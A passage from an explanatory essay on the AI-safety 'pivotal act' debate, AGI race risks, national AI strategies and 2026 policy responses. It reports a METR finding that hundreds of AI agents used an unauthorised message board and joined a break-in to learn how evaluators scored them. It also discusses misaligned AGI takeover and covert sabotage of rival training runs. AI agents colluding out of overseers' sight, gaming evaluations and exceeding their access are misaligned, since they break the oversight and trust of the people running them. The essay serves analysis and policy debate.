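They argued that each of these may be false, and that the framing may lead people to develop and release AI faster than is responsible.

The physicists at Los Alamos could test a bomb in the desert and see whether it exploded. A team planning a pivotal act would have no such test. If alignment comes in degrees, "the first group with an aligned AGI" is a much vaguer description than it looks, and a team in a hurry could convince itself that it qualified. MIRI might reply that the degrees matter only up to a point, because everybody either survives the AI's first dangerous job or doesn't. MIRI now shares the practical conclusion anyway, since it opposes even a single international project.

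The pivotal act plan also has a problem if alignment succeeds. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), points out that an AI that reliably does what its operators want will do so when they want something terrible. Even if alignment keeps an AGI from taking over the world itself, its owners might use it to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought many current alignment methods plausibly make such misuse easier, though some approaches need not. A team attempting a pivotal act needs the kind of AI that obeys its operators best, which is also the kind they could most easily abuse. Arbital's warning about moral hazard had already made this point about task-directed AGI.

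The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race between countries to build AGI could lead to five kinds of catastrophe: a misaligned AGI seizes control, someone misuses an aligned one, a country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI first, many smaller disruptions add up until societies collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AIs that are doing what they were told. These rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others.

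If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. A pivotal act that removed only the first would lower the total to about 19%, and it might raise the second and third, since it would give one group an obedient AGI and other countries a reason to attack. The example favors the critics' case by making all five equally likely. Yudkowsky considers the first close to certain, so the others hardly matter to him by comparison.

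Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) presented the case to scholars of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warned that a country that races might lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. Rivals can count one another's missiles, but nobody can reliably measure AI ability, so two countries might each believe they were ahead. A state might also fear that a rival's AI could soon locate its nuclear submarines. Some analysts doubt this is possible, but a government that believes it may still be quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues saw no sign yet that China was determined to race to superintelligence.

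### National strategies with the same structure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He expected the American government to take over the leading AI effort within a few years, and wanted it to stay far enough ahead of China to have time for safety. It could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on who could build superintelligence. This is most of MIRI's 2017 plan, with a government in place of the careful company. Both plans rely on a lead that gives the developer time for safety and the power to stop everyone else afterwards. Aschenbrenner was much more confident than MIRI that people could align the AI. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme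 like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI predicted that China and other states would sabotage any rival that openly sought dominance. They expected the sabotage to begin with covert hacking to spoil training runs and to escalate, if nothing else worked, to attacks on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Two months earlier, Wang had taken out the newspaper advertisement telling Trump to win the AI war.

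Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, every great power is ready to do to the others roughly what the GPU-melting machines would have done, and the threat is supposed to make the act unnecessary. This works only if each side can see how far the others have got and strike in time, and a fast takeoff could leave a rival a few weeks to notice and decide. The strategy also does nothing about an accident in a project that rivals consider too unimportant to attack. The paper relies on separate controls on chips and model theft to deal with smaller groups.

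In September 2026, RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, published a longer list of seven possible strategies for the United States. Several of them correspond closely to positions in the pivotal act debate. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the list in his newsletter, Clark (2026), *Import AI 473*.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Nearest position in the pivotal act debate |
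|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress everyone else's | MIRI's 2017 plan, carried out by a state |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | The single world project that MIRI rejected in 2025 |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents | Christiano's many modest measures |
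| Moratorium | Seek a global halt that countries can verify | MIRI's draft agreement |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes | The same halt, imposed by one country |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI | None |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition make AI safe | None |

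Which of these strategies makes sense depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. The 2022 argument between Critch and Wentworth was mostly about restraint, and much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about decisive advantage. RAND's researchers declined to guess the answers and recommended a strategy they called Freedom of Action, in which the government pays now for things that keep its options open, such as ways to verify an agreement and plans for an emergency. Clark thought American policy looked more like acceleration, and compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

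Keeping options open is sensible if they all remain available, but a moratorium gets harder each year as algorithms improve and trained models spread. A government that waits to find out whether the danger is close may therefore lose the strategy it would then want most.

### What outsiders did in 2026

Critch's alternative to the pivotal act depended on the hope that influential outsiders would act once they saw what unfinished AI systems could do. They saw little that would alarm a government until 2026, when they saw much more.

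Mythos came closest to the demonstration Critch had in mind, because its developer publicised what it could do before others had the same ability. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident. According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. Weeks later Coxon left Anthropic, writing that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, Gioino reported. Soares, whom Coxon had contacted beforehand, had suggested organising colleagues instead of resigning, but later said he was very glad Coxon had ignored him.

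The press had also become more willing to print such views. In October 2026, *Time* published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. That is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but more than enough to justify drastic measures if it is even roughly right.

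California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive for every company that might be sued next. But it comes after the damage, reaches only companies that an American court can punish, and would be no use after the kind of accident MIRI fears.

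In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China had agreed to hold regular discussions and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without saying what these were. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any of the written statements. The channel is the only actual arrangement among these, since the others are known only from what officials said about the meeting.

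Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the strongest statement. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. But he indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

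By early December, none of these steps had capped how capable an AI anyone may train. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump still declaring in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The record only partly supports Critch's hope. Officials no longer laughed at the question, and they began to build some of the contacts that an agreement would need. Wentworth's suspicion that governments would watch frightening demonstrations and still not ban anything has held up so far.

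Even the partial success may have other causes. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* traced Trump's acceptance of some regulation to voters' anger at technology companies before the midterm elections. He had accepted it by March 2026, before the break-in, and his plan dealt with child safety and electricity prices while aiming to override state AI laws. The talks between Washington and Beijing had a precedent in the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and needed an agenda for its G20 presidency. The companies' own requests for a slowdown in September also made it much easier for politicians to agree with them. Critch might fairly count that as his plan working, since he wanted companies to help outsiders regulate them.

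The link to the incidents is stronger in some cases than in others. California's lawsuit is about the break-in and could not have happened without it. The superpowers would also probably not have set up an incident channel unless they were worried about incidents. But a government that knew nothing about the events at Hugging Face could have written the Manchester Compact. A binding limit on training would be much harder to attribute to elections or diplomatic habit, because countries that adopted it would lose money and perhaps their place in the AI race.
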